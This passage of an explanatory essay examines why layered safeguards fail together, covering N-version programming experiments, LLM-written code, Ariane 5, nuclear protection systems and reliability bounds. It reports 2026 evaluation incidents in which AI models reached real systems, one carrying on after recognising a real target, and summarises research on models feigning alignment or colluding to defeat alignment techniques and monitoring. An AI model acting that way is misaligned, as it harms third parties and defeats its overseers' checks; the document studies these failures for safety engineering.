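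Separate development still helped. The published counts imply that a randomly chosen program failed on 0.07% of inputs, but on 1.8% of the inputs where another program had failed. That is a 26-fold increase, but the second program was still right on more than 98% of those inputs. A single program failed on average on 702 inputs per million, and a majority vote of three failed on about 37, a 19-fold improvement. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on about one. Voting would therefore have been enough for an engineer who needed ten times fewer failures, but would have fallen far short of a 600-fold reduction promised to a regulator.

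### Would better programming have prevented it?

Avizienis and several of his former students argued that the experiment had tested careless programming rather than their method. They complained that the programs were small, 200 acceptance tests were too few, and the student programmers had followed no common development process. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered each of these objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

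They defended the quality of their programs by noting that these failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, while the programs in an earlier experiment by John Kelly, one of the critics, had failed on 27%. They acknowledged that the comparison is unfair because Kelly may have chosen his 100 tests to be difficult. They also explained that the students had done their own testing before the 200 tests.

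The critics also said that a later experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), had produced different results. Its six teams had made 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. But counting identical faults doesn't test whether programs fail on the same inputs, and Knight and Leveson found no sign that anyone had run that test. They added that the UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams little room to differ. Knight and Leveson's own specification was six pages long and described only what the program had to do.

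A detailed specification prevents misunderstandings that several teams might share, but it also makes them more likely to choose the same design, and any error in that design will appear in every version. If the company tells its contractors exactly how to recognise a duplicate invoice, their checkers will probably miss the same duplicates.

The best answer to the critics came from another experiment, in which a NASA-led group that included Kelly had 20 programs written at four universities and ran them on 921,000 inputs. The development method was close to the one the critics recommended, and the group also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. A single program failed on 0.6% of inputs on average, and three programs voting together failed on 0.02%, so voting again reduced failures substantially, in this case about 30-fold.

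More testing might not solve the problem either. In a study of eight programs, Timothy Shimeall and Leveson found that extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. A plausible reason is that test designers overlook the same cases as the programmers.

Neither side had evidence about large systems built by professional teams, because students wrote all the programs and the programs were short. However, the most experienced real-time programmer in the 1986 experiment shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson restricted their conclusion to the one problem they had studied and did not claim that N-version programming was useless. *Modelling software design diversity*, a later review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), similarly concluded that using different versions can be expected to make a system somewhat more reliable than a single version,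 but that specialists disagree about how much and nobody can assume the versions fail independently.

### When language models write the versions

For a long time, only a few safety-critical industries used N-version programming, because three versions of a program cost about three times as much as one. A language model can write dozens in an afternoon. But models learn from much of the same code, so there is good reason to suspect they tend to fail on the same problems.

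Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, gave twelve models 224 problems from programming contests. Each model wrote five solutions to each problem for every combination of five languages and three prompt styles. The researchers discarded the 40.8% of solutions that failed any of three basic tests. They ran the rest on ten ordinary tests per problem and an average of about 21 edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size.

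On ordinary tests, 65.9% of pairs of faulty solutions failed together significantly more often than chance would predict, and on edge cases 71.8% did. The chance prediction assumes that all tests of a problem are equally hard, so unequal difficulty shows up in these figures as dependence. That is the right comparison for anyone who wants to multiply failure rates, because Eckhardt and Lee showed that unequal difficulty is enough to make the product wrong.

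To see how much this matters, Nogueira and colleagues simulated majority votes and compared the improvement with what independent failures would have produced. For example, suppose a single program solves 88% of problems and a vote of independent programs would solve 93%. A vote that reaches 90% has then realised 0.4 of the available gain. In the experiment, average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. The votes realised the following shares of the gain:

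| Source of the versions | Three versions | Five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| One model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Two or more models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| One programming language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Two or more languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| One style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Two or more styles | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Using different models made the biggest difference. Rewording the prompt for the same model hardly mattered, even though one of the prompts told the model to find an unconventional solution. The choice of models also mattered a good deal. The two models whose failures overlapped least, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59% of the gain with three versions and 69% with five. For one pair of weak models, a vote among five versions did worse than the average of those versions.

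But no combination of models did better than the best single model. GPT-OSS alone reached a reliability of 0.98, while the most reliable pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97. Combining different models therefore helped only users who couldn't tell which one was best. The experiment left out the largest models available, so stronger ones may behave differently. Among the models tested, the stronger ones had less in common with the others, but each still tended to repeat its own errors.

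Programs can also share a fault without failing the same tests. The researchers read about 650 partly correct solutions to 15 of the problems. One problem asked how values on a grid were connected. For that problem, 34 solutions failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of using overall quantities, such as the grid's dimensions, instead of the arrangement of the values. Counting shared test failures would have made these programs look more different than they were.

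### The 1986 experiment with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI in place of the students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They gave the original specification to five coding agents, which are programs that let a language model write, run and correct code. The agents made 69 attempts, using 23 underlying models and three programming languages (Pascal, Python and Rust). The researchers then ran the 48 programs that passed the 200 acceptance tests on a million random inputs.

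More than half of the accepted programs, 27 of the 48, never failed, compared with six of the 27 in 1986. The other 21 did not fail independently. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, where independence predicts about 115. Changing the language didn't help. The Python, Rust and Pascal programs each had 419 coincident failures within their own group, against about 24, 5 and 3 expected. (Shape of Code gives slightly different counts for each language but reaches the same conclusion.)

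The main cause was a geometric mistake. Two of the 15 conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method finds the smallest circle that contains all three points, but many of the programs found the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5) fit inside a circle of radius 2 centered at (2, 0), but the circle through all three has a radius of 4.25. If the given radius is 3, a faulty program incorrectly outputs that the points don't fit.

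Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Some did come from ambiguity, since the specification didn't say how to measure certain angles, and the choice mattered once the comparison function ignored small differences. But the circle mistake, which accounts for most of the coincident failures, is an ordinary error in geometry. A warning in the specification might have prevented it, but only if the writer had foreseen the mistake.

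Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the possible groups never failed. The totals imply that 18 of the 21 faulty programs failed on the same 419 inputs. On those inputs, voting reduced the average number of failures by only a sixth, from 157 to 131. On all the other inputs, it reduced the average from 230 to nearly zero, mainly because the other programs outvoted one very bad program that had failed 10,469 times in total.

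Voting therefore removed the failures peculiar to one program and left most of the shared ones. A system might avoid more of the shared failures by treating disagreement as a reason to stop, as the Gothenburg signals did. Of the 48 programs, 18 fail on the 419 inputs, so both programs in a randomly chosen pair fail on them 13.6% of the time. A two-program system that stopped at any disagreement would give a wrong answer on at most 57 of those inputs on average, compared with 131 for a vote of three. But it would also stop on nearly half of the 419 inputs, and whenever one program failed on any other input.

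## How can one shared assumption disable several layers?

Separately written programs can fail on the same input just because the problem is hard. Layers can also fail together on easy cases if they depend on the same thing and it is wrong. A single fault, assumption or event that makes several layers fail at once is called a common cause.

The corrupted supplier list in the payment example is such a cause. The payment gate approved a payment to a fraudster because it relied on the account number listed for Birch, and a language model that looked up the account on the same list would approve the payment too. With a correct list, either safeguard could have caught the fraud by comparing the payment's account number with the listed one.

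### What layers can share

A list of suppliers is only one of the things that two safeguards might have in common.

| What the layers share | How it could defeat both payment safeguards |
|---|---|
| Specification | The company's policy forbids paying the same invoice number twice, so both accept invoice 1047-A after 1047 |
| Input data | Both look up Birch's account on the corrupted list |
| Platform | Both run on one server, and when it crashes the payment software treats silence as approval |
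| Supplier | One vendor maintains both, and its latest update leaves them in test mode |
| Training data | Two language models learned from the same public text, which contains no examples of a new kind of fraud |
| Author | One programmer wrote the rules and the model's instructions, and assumed that every invoice is in dollars |

Only the training-data case needs two language models. The others can make a rule checker and a language model fail together, even though they work differently. A company can limit the harm from some common causes without removing them. If the payment software holds every payment until both safeguards return a result, a server crash delays payments instead of letting a bad one through.

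Reliability engineers have long had to allow for such events, because backup pumps in a nuclear power plant can fail together. Their simplest tool is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each layer's misses have a common cause that makes every other layer miss too, and that the rest are independent. If n layers each have miss rate p, then approximately

joint miss rate = βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

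Suppose each payment safeguard misses 100 of 1,000 bad payments and β, the share of misses with a common cause, is 0.1. Then 10 bad payments get through no matter how many layers there are. With two layers, another 8 get through by coincidence, for a total of 18, compared with 10 under the product rule. A third layer reduces the total to about 11, compared with 1 under the product rule. With two layers, this β corresponds to a miss correlation φ of only 0.09.

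For pumps and valves, engineers can estimate β from records of past failures, but a company with two new safeguards has no such records. The model also assumes that common-cause misses shrink in proportion as each layer improves. If the company halved both safeguards' miss rates, the model would predict 5 common-cause misses instead of 10. But if the corrupted list caused all 10, a better language model that still relied on the list would miss all 10.

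### A floor under the joint miss rate

It is often clearer to give the common cause a probability of its own. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, does this as part of a proposed design for preventing catastrophic misuse of generative AI. Suppose a common cause is present with probability γ and, at worst, defeats every layer. When it is absent, which has probability 1 − γ, the layers fail independently and layer i misses with probability εᵢ. Adding the two cases gives

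joint miss rate = γ + (1 − γ) × ε₁ × ε₂ × … × εₙ

Eslamimehr states this as an upper bound, since a common cause might defeat only some of the layers. If it does defeat all of them, the joint miss rate can never fall below γ. With γ at 0.001 and layers that otherwise miss 10% each, the results are:

| Number of layers | Product rule | With the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.1% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.1% |
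| 3 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

Going from three layers to six only halves the misses here, although the product rule would give a thousandfold reduction. Each new layer still blocks some good payments.

To get the joint miss rate below a target δ, the company must first get γ below δ. If δ is 0.05% and γ is 0.1%, the company cannot meet the target by adding or improving layers. If it reduces γ to 0.02%, perhaps by confirming changes to the supplier list by telephone, four of the same layers bring the joint miss rate down to about 0.03%.

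Without assuming anything about how the layers depend on each other, Eslamimehr proves only that a stack misses no more than its best layer does. The floor formula gives a lower miss rate because it assumes the layers fail independently when the common cause is absent. If some cases are hard for every layer, the true miss rate can be higher than the formula's.

The average can also hide when the losses occur. If the supplier list is wrong on one day in a thousand, the safeguards let every payment to the fraudster through that day and work normally on the other 999. A test on an ordinary day wouldn't find the problem. Eslamimehr treats γ as something to measure through exercises in which people attack the system or its conditions change.

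### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996, Europe's Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and exploded on its first flight, about 40 seconds into the flight sequence. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the rocket had two inertial reference systems, which measured its orientation and movement and had identical hardware and software. One was active, and the main computer would switch to the other if the active unit failed.

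The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. It included a function that aligned the unit before launch and kept running during the first part of the flight. On Ariane 4, keeping it running let the countdown restart quickly if it stopped in its last seconds, because a normal alignment took 45 minutes or more. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the function, but the engineers kept it "for commonality reasons".

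During flight, the function converted a value related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit whole number, which can't exceed 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables that might cause errors when converted. They protected four but left three unprotected, including this one, to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They reasoned that these three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That was true of this value on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, and the value became too large to fit in 16 bits.

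The specification required a unit to shut down after any such error. The backup ran the same code and was measuring the same motion, so both units shut down almost simultaneously. The main computer then processed a diagnostic message from the active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

Shutting down a unit makes sense if a random hardware fault has damaged it and the other unit is healthy. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found that engineers in the Ariane programme had considered only random hardware faults. A design error affects every copy, so the second unit gave no protection, and the shutdown rule switched off two undamaged units. The Board suggested that the computers could have continued to supply their best estimates.

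The tests depended on the same assumption as the backup. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the supplier never tested the unit on that trajectory. Engineers simulated complete flights with software models in place of the real units. The Board criticised the assumption that separate tests or previous use on Ariane 4 had already validated the units. It concluded that a ground test using simulated flight data would have exposed the fault.

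A separate team writing the backup's software might have prevented the crash by leaving out the unneeded function or protecting the conversion. But that team would have worked from a specification with the same omission, so its software could have failed too.

### When one model writes the code and its checks

Suppose the company asks a language model to build a new payment gate with "a daily limit of 10,000". The company means 10,000 in total, but the model interprets this as 10,000 per supplier. It writes code and a formal rule that both apply the limit to each supplier separately, and a test that checks that the gate blocks a payment of 10,001 to Acme. The code passes the test, and a proof checker could confirm that it satisfies the rule, but with 30 approved suppliers the agent can now spend 300,000 a day.

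Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, examines software projects in which one family of models writes the code, defends it and looks for flaws. When the same process writes the code and the tests, both rest on the same assumptions. The tests then confirm that the program fits those assumptions, which may not match what the user needs.

Using a reviewer from a different company helps only partly. Ghanem lists six things that two models or tools can share: training data, an underlying model, training methods, surrounding software and instructions, a method of checking, and the standard they check against. For example, two companies may train their models on much of the same public code. Ghanem cites a study in which Tihanyi and colleagues examined about 331,000 C programs written by nine models. At least 62% of the programs had security flaws, and the models made broadly the same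 mistakes.

Ghanem proposes measuring the dependence by dividing the rate at which a reviewer misses the builder's own flaws by the rate at which it misses flaws from an independent source. If a model misses 50% of the flaws in its own code but only 20% of those that somebody else planted, the ratio is 2.5. A ratio of 1 would indicate independence. Ghanem reports no new experiment, and the hypothesis that builder, defender and tester all fail together remains untested. The evidence so far concerns pairs, such as two generated programs, or a model judging another model's output.

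Deterministic tools help because they don't rely on a model's assumptions about what correct code looks like. A program that detects invalid memory access will flag it however normal the code looks. But it can't detect that the spending limit applies to the wrong thing, and neither can a proof checker that uses the model's own rule. Someone has to compare that rule with what the company wanted.

A human reviewer who reads the model's explanation first may fail to do this. In an experiment by Perry and colleagues that Ghanem cites, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. A reviewer who writes down what the limit should mean before opening the code is more likely to notice if the code does something different.

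### One test environment, four companies

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had reached real organisations' computer systems during security tests. All four companies had used the same contractor, Irregular, which tests AI models for security risks before release, so the failures were not independent.

OpenAI (2026) reported that a faulty configuration had connected Irregular's test environment to the internet, and that other companies had related incidents in the same environment. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular called the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular confirmed, after Google's disclosure, that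 all four companies' breaches were part of one issue.

The accounts differ on how narrow that issue was. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces it to a single test scenario, in which a fictional company had the same name as a real website. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in three different scenarios. The unintended internet connection therefore seems to describe the common cause better than the shared name does.

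In Anthropic's tests, the mistaken belief that there was no connection weakened several layers:

- The network barrier that was supposed to contain the tests did not exist.
- Anthropic's instructions told the models that they had no internet access, so the models generally treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.
- Anthropic had left off the classifiers and monitoring that it uses for publicly available models, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. Anthropic acknowledges that this is safe only when the test is properly contained.
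- Neither company noticed the connection at the time. Checking every route to the internet beforehand, or monitoring the tests as they ran, could have revealed it.

Despite the false belief, one of the three models eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped, although it had already gained access. Another recognised that it had reached a real system but carried on.

The incidents were also rare enough that a casual review could miss them. Anthropic found six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Irregular adds that monitoring is difficult in these tests because the models' legitimate work looks like an attack.

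One advantage of a common cause is that a single repair can remove it for everyone. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. By the time of OpenAI's statement on 4 August, Irregular had said the problems were no longer active.

Treating the disclosures as four independent breakdowns makes the evidence about the models look stronger than it is and obscures how much the companies depend on one contractor. But that contractor doesn't account for every such incident in 2026. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) points out that the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, began in OpenAI's own test environment, and that another firm tested the model Kimi. OpenAI says that in a case at the UK's AI Security Institute, the testers had deliberately allowed internet access.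 Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes events in October that involved another evaluator, Trajectory Labs.

### Do alignment techniques fail under the same conditions?

Developers also hope to combine several ways of making AI models pursue the goals their makers intend, which researchers call alignment. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked whether seven such techniques would fail under the same conditions:

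- **Human feedback** rewards a model for answers that people prefer.
- **AI feedback** has another model give the ratings, following written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training** uses a weaker supervisor to teach a more capable model.
- **Debate** has two models argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- **Representation engineering** finds and changes patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty.
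- **Scientist AI** is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.
- **Iterated amplification** has a person divide hard tasks among weaker AI systems and then trains a stronger one on the combined work.

Dung and Mai chose seven conditions that might defeat more than one technique. For each of the 49 pairs, they used existing research and their own reasoning to judge whether the condition would leave a non-negligible chance of failure. Their table gives these answers:

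| Condition | Techniques it could defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't pay the extra cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| Abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early to pretend to be aligned | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
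| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow task causes broad misbehavior | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging a task is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Good behavior in training generalises dangerously | All except Scientist AI | |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are vulnerable to the same six conditions, and human feedback to five of them. All three are also the easiest techniques to add to current training methods, so the easiest combination to adopt has some of the most overlapping weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, because dangerous generalisation is the only condition that could defeat both. However, nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model. Scientist AI and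 iterated amplification avoid most of the conditions but may cost more than competing companies are willing to pay.

The table can't show how often real techniques would fail together. It records whether a condition could defeat a technique, but not how likely the condition is or how often the technique would fail under it. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, four programs shared the cosine mistake, but it rarely caused them to fail together. Two alignment techniques with the same weakness might also fail in different situations.

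Some of the judgements are also uncertain. In their table, Dung and Mai mark sudden growth in abilities as unclear for Scientist AI, but in the text they count it as a way for the technique to fail. They also write that AI systems working on parts of an amplified task might deceive people or collude, but in the table they rule out both as ways for iterated amplification to fail. Including them would raise its count from two conditions to four. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and they leave out monitoring and other safeguards that limit harm from a badly aligned model. Those safeguards work differently and may have different weaknesses.

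The table does include candidates for the common cause in the floor formula. Dangerous generalisation is the most obvious, because it threatens six of the seven techniques. To calculate a floor from it, a developer would need the probability that it occurs and defeats every technique in use, but Dung and Mai don't estimate that probability.

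## When may failure probabilities be multiplied?

Multiplying two safeguards' miss rates usually gives too low a figure for the chance that both fail, because some cases are hard for both and a common cause can defeat both. The exception is a pair in which one safeguard is so simple that it may never fail. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) proves that the chance of both failing is then no higher than the other safeguard's failure rate multiplied by the probability that the simple one has any critical fault.

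### A reactor with two shutdown systems

The idea came from the difficulty of assessing Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. The station has two protection systems, and either one can shut the reactor down. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, partly because it also tests its own hardware and manages its spare equipment. Nobody thought it plausible that so much software was free of faults, so regulators instead required it to fail on no more than one in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor needs to shut down).

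The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less. Its design is simple enough that an engineer might argue it contains no faults, and a regulator might accept that as probable, though not certain. Each system also has four redundant channels and acts when two of them signal it to (Betts and Welbourne, 1992, *Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications*). Redundant channels protect against broken parts but not against a design error they all share, as Ariane 5 showed.

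The same pattern appears in a later design, the UK HPR1000, for which ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, accepted a hardware-based secondary system as adequately diverse.

### Why the product holds

Call the complex system channel A and the simple one channel B. Let pA be the chance that A fails on a randomly chosen demand. Let pB be the chance that B is imperfect, meaning that it would fail critically on at least one demand.

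A particular device either has a fault or doesn't, so it may seem odd to give a probability that it has one. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, explain a closely related result with two urns. The first urn holds a ball for every demand that might arrive, and the ball is black if A fails on that demand. The second holds a ball for every version of B that a team of the same competence, following the same process, might have built, and the ball is black if that version is imperfect. Building B is like drawing one ball from the second urn, and each demand is like drawing one from the first.

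The proof takes three steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail, so it cannot fail when A succeeds or B is perfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails whenever A does. The chance of a system failure is then at most the chance that A fails and B is imperfect.
3. Learning that B has a fault somewhere does not reveal which demand has arrived, so it leaves A's chance of failing on that demand unchanged. The two probabilities therefore multiply.

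P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = pA × pB

The third step would not work for two ordinary safeguards, because a failure of B would suggest that the demand is hard for A too. But whether B is imperfect doesn't depend on the demand, so hard demands can't link B's imperfection to A's failures.

Suppose the invoice company wants to prevent more than 10,000 from leaving its account in a day. Safeguard A is a language model that reviews payments and misses 10% of those that would break the limit. Safeguard B is the gate that keeps a running total, and engineers estimate a 1% chance that it has any fault that could let payments break the limit. The product of the two probabilities is 0.1%.

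Suppose instead that B is a checker that misses 1% of these payments. The numbers are the same, but the joint miss rate could be as high as 1%, because A might miss every payment that B misses. A checker that misses 1% of payments is certainly imperfect, so pB is 1 and Littlewood and Rushby's bound is only 10%, the same as for A alone.

The 0.1% is also an average that no single company would experience. If 100 companies each build such a gate and one gate is faulty, 99 companies never break the limit. The other might let through every limit-breaking payment its model misses, which is 100 of every 1,000. For a company that could not survive that outcome, the 1% chance of a faulty gate matters more than the 0.1% average.

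The product also applies only to demands that both channels are meant to handle. A minister told Parliament that Sizewell's primary system would protect against all faults and its secondary system against "the less unlikely faults", according to Hansard (1989). In the rarest emergencies, the reactor would depend on the software alone. If 5% of demands were such emergencies, and the software failed on one in 1,000 of them, this would add 5 × 10⁻⁵ to the overall failure probability. With a pB of 1%, that is five times the product for the demands that both systems cover.

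### Chance in the world and doubt in the assessor

The proof treats pA and pB as known, but in practice someone has to estimate them. Littlewood and Rushby use a coin to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Nobody can predict the next toss of a fair coin, however much they study it. If the coin might be bent, its chance of landing heads is also uncertain, but more tosses will reduce that uncertainty. Statisticians call chance in the world aleatory uncertainty and an observer's doubt about it epistemic uncertainty.

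The assessor's doubt can bring back the dependence that the proof removed. If A fails a test, the assessor may wonder whether the developers understood the requirements, and so become less confident in B too.

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the developers understood them. If they did, the failure probabilities pA and pB are both 1%, and if they didn't, both are 50%. To estimate the chance that both fail, the assessor should multiply pA by pB in each case and then average the products, which gives 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 25%, or about 2.5%. Averaging first gives 5.9% for each, and multiplying those averages gives about 0.35%, roughly a seventh of the correct figure.

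Littlewood and Rushby collect these shared doubts in a single number, C. It is the assessor's probability that something common to both channels is wrong, such as a misunderstood safety requirement or a faulty shared sensor. They assume that in this case A is certain to fail and B is certain to be imperfect. If PA and PB are the assessor's average estimates when nothing common is wrong, then

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB ≤ C + PA × PB

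This has the same form as Eslamimehr's floor formula. But Eslamimehr multiplies the layers' miss rates and must assume that the layers fail independently when the common cause is absent. Here PB is a probability of imperfection, so the multiplication is valid however often the two channels fail on the same demands, provided the assessor's remaining doubts about A and B are unrelated.

Littlewood and Rushby argue that this is reasonable, because only common causes give an assessor a sound reason to link the two estimates. If A tends to fail on certain demands, an imperfect B might too, but the bound already covers the worst case for an imperfect B. Zhao and colleagues, who include Littlewood, are less confident, because a failure of A may suggest that the whole problem is difficult, which would make a fault in B more likely. An assessor who accepts this has to make C large enough to cover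 this dependence.

The table gives the expected number of failures per million demands when PB is 10⁻².

| C | PA | Channel A alone | Both channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 1,010 | 20 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² | 10,010 | 110 |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 1,999 | 1,010 |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 10,990 | 1,100 |

The top row uses Littlewood and Rushby's figures and gives a failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁵, half of it from C. An AI component that fails ten times as often raises the total to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. Most of that comes from the product, so improving either channel is worthwhile.

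If C is 10⁻³, it accounts for nearly all the risk. Making the AI component ten times as reliable only lowers expected failures from 1,100 to 1,010. Reducing PB to 10⁻⁴ instead lowers them to 1,001. No improvement to either channel can bring them below 1,000.

### How small can the shared doubt be?

Littlewood and Rushby think an assessor could plausibly defend a C of 10⁻⁷ for two channels that share almost nothing, but they suggest 10⁻⁵, borrowing from the British practice of setting claim limits. A claim limit is the smallest failure probability that assessors will accept, however good the supporting argument. British assessors commonly set it at around 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for any system, and guidance for civil nuclear plants recommended 10⁻⁵ for common-cause faults. If engineers could argue for ever lower values of C, it might no longer cover the doubts that link the two channels, and multiplying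 PA by PB would no longer be safe.

The limit matters most for very reliable systems. If PA and PB are both 10⁻⁴, their product is 10⁻⁸, but if C is 10⁻⁵, the bound stays at about 10⁻⁵. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that people may be right to distrust claims of extreme reliability, or that C may be too crude because it combines real common causes with an assessor's difficulty in separating two beliefs.

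Sizewell B's assessors ran into the same limit. Daly and Orme (1992) report in *The reliability of the Sizewell `B´ reactor protection system* that the claimed reliability was limited by the common-mode failure rates the assessors had assigned, not by random failures. Zhao and colleagues cite a much stronger claim for a later British reactor design, the UK EPR, that its combined safety systems would fail on one demand in a billion. To support that claim with this formula, an assessor would have to set C 10,000 times below the recommended limit.

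Caution about software can also distort the rest of a safety assessment. According to a research report published by ONR, analysts lack guidance on producing best estimates of software reliability, so software failures can artificially dominate models of a plant's risk.

Assessors are even less familiar with PB than with C. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for a simple, thoroughly analyzed channel, but they acknowledge that nobody has experience assessing probabilities of imperfection, so they use 10⁻² in their example.

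### What tests can show about perfection

A single critical failure in testing proves that B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby say that the engineers must then replace the whole channel, because they can no longer claim it is perfect. Passing tests is much weaker evidence of perfection, since a program that fails once in ten billion demands will also pass almost any test. Zhao and colleagues report that even an infinite run of successes may not justify more confidence in perfection if the assessor starts with only limited beliefs.

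They therefore ask for slightly less. They call B quasi-perfect if its failure probability is no more than some tiny number ε. If pB is now the chance that B is not quasi-perfect, then

P(system fails) ≤ ε(1 − pB) + pA × pB

The new first term covers a quasi-perfect B, which can let the system fail with probability at most ε. Setting ε to zero gives the original bound.

How small ε should be depends on how often the system has to act. A reactor with two demands a year for 50 years faces 100 demands, so an ε of 10⁻⁴ gives a 99% chance that B never fails in that time. A gate that has to stop a million dangerous actions needs an ε of 10⁻⁸ for the same 99% chance. The reactor's ε may still be too large for the bound to be useful. If pA is 10⁻³ and pB is 10⁻², ε adds about 10⁻⁴ to the bound, ten times the product of pA and pB.

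Zhao and colleagues calculated how tests would change an assessor's confidence, using figures loosely based on the 1986 experiment, in which six of 27 programs never failed. With ε set to 10⁻⁶, the upper limit on the chance that B is not quasi-perfect starts at 78%. It falls to 76% after 1,000 successful tests, 74% after 100,000 and 0.014% after ten million. A program that fails on two demands in a million has an 82% chance of passing 100,000 tests but almost no chance of passing ten million. Unless engineers can run millions of tests, most of the confidence in B has to come from its simplicity and analysis of its design.

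### Bounds that require less from the assessor

C is hard to estimate, so Littlewood and Povyakalo looked for a bound that doesn't use it. Littlewood and Rushby summarise the result as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that pA is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% sure that pB is below 10⁻⁴. The chance that at least one claim is wrong is at most 5% + 10% = 15%, however the doubts are related. The assessor can therefore be at least 85% sure that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸.

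This puts no limit on how bad the other 15% could be. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, an assessor is 95% sure that pA is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% sure that pB is below 10⁻². The average failure probability could still be about 5%, because the remaining doubt might include the possibility that A and B both always fail. If the assessor is also certain that pA is at most 10⁻³ and pB at most 10⁻¹, that figure falls to about 5 × 10⁻⁶.

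The argument depends almost entirely on those ceilings, and a ceiling on pA is very hard to justify for an AI component. For example, the miss rate of Alotaibi and Ahmed's wording filter depended entirely on the kind of attack.

If neither safeguard could plausibly be perfect, as with two language-model judges, a designer needs a different argument. Engineers working on a two-channel protection system told Littlewood and Povyakalo that they planned to multiply failure probabilities of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² to claim 10⁻⁶, believing both figures were pessimistic enough to make up for any modest dependence. In *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* (2012), Littlewood and Povyakalo object that this relies on caution about each channel to offset optimism about the pair, without measuring how large either is. A miss correlation φ of only 0.01 would raise the joint failure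 probability to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, 11 times the claimed figure.

Littlewood and Povyakalo ask the assessor for a doubt d, the probability that the channels do worse than independent ones. A pair can never do worse than its better channel, so if that is A, the joint failure probability is at most

(1 − d) × pA × pB + d × pA

For two payment safeguards that each miss 10%, a doubt of 10% gives 1.9%, almost twice the product rule's 1%.

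Testing the two channels together can reduce the doubt. Suppose the assessor believes the real failure probabilities are no worse than 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. With a doubt of 10%, the assessor would need to see 43,667 demands without a system failure to support the claim of 10⁻⁶. That is about ten times as many tests as engineers could run on Sizewell B's software, though faster computers have since made such numbers feasible. With a doubt of 1%, 1,055 demands would be enough. But a doubt of only 1% is a strong claim to make about two language models, since failures tend to coincide when some cases are hard for both.

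### When the simple channel acts needlessly

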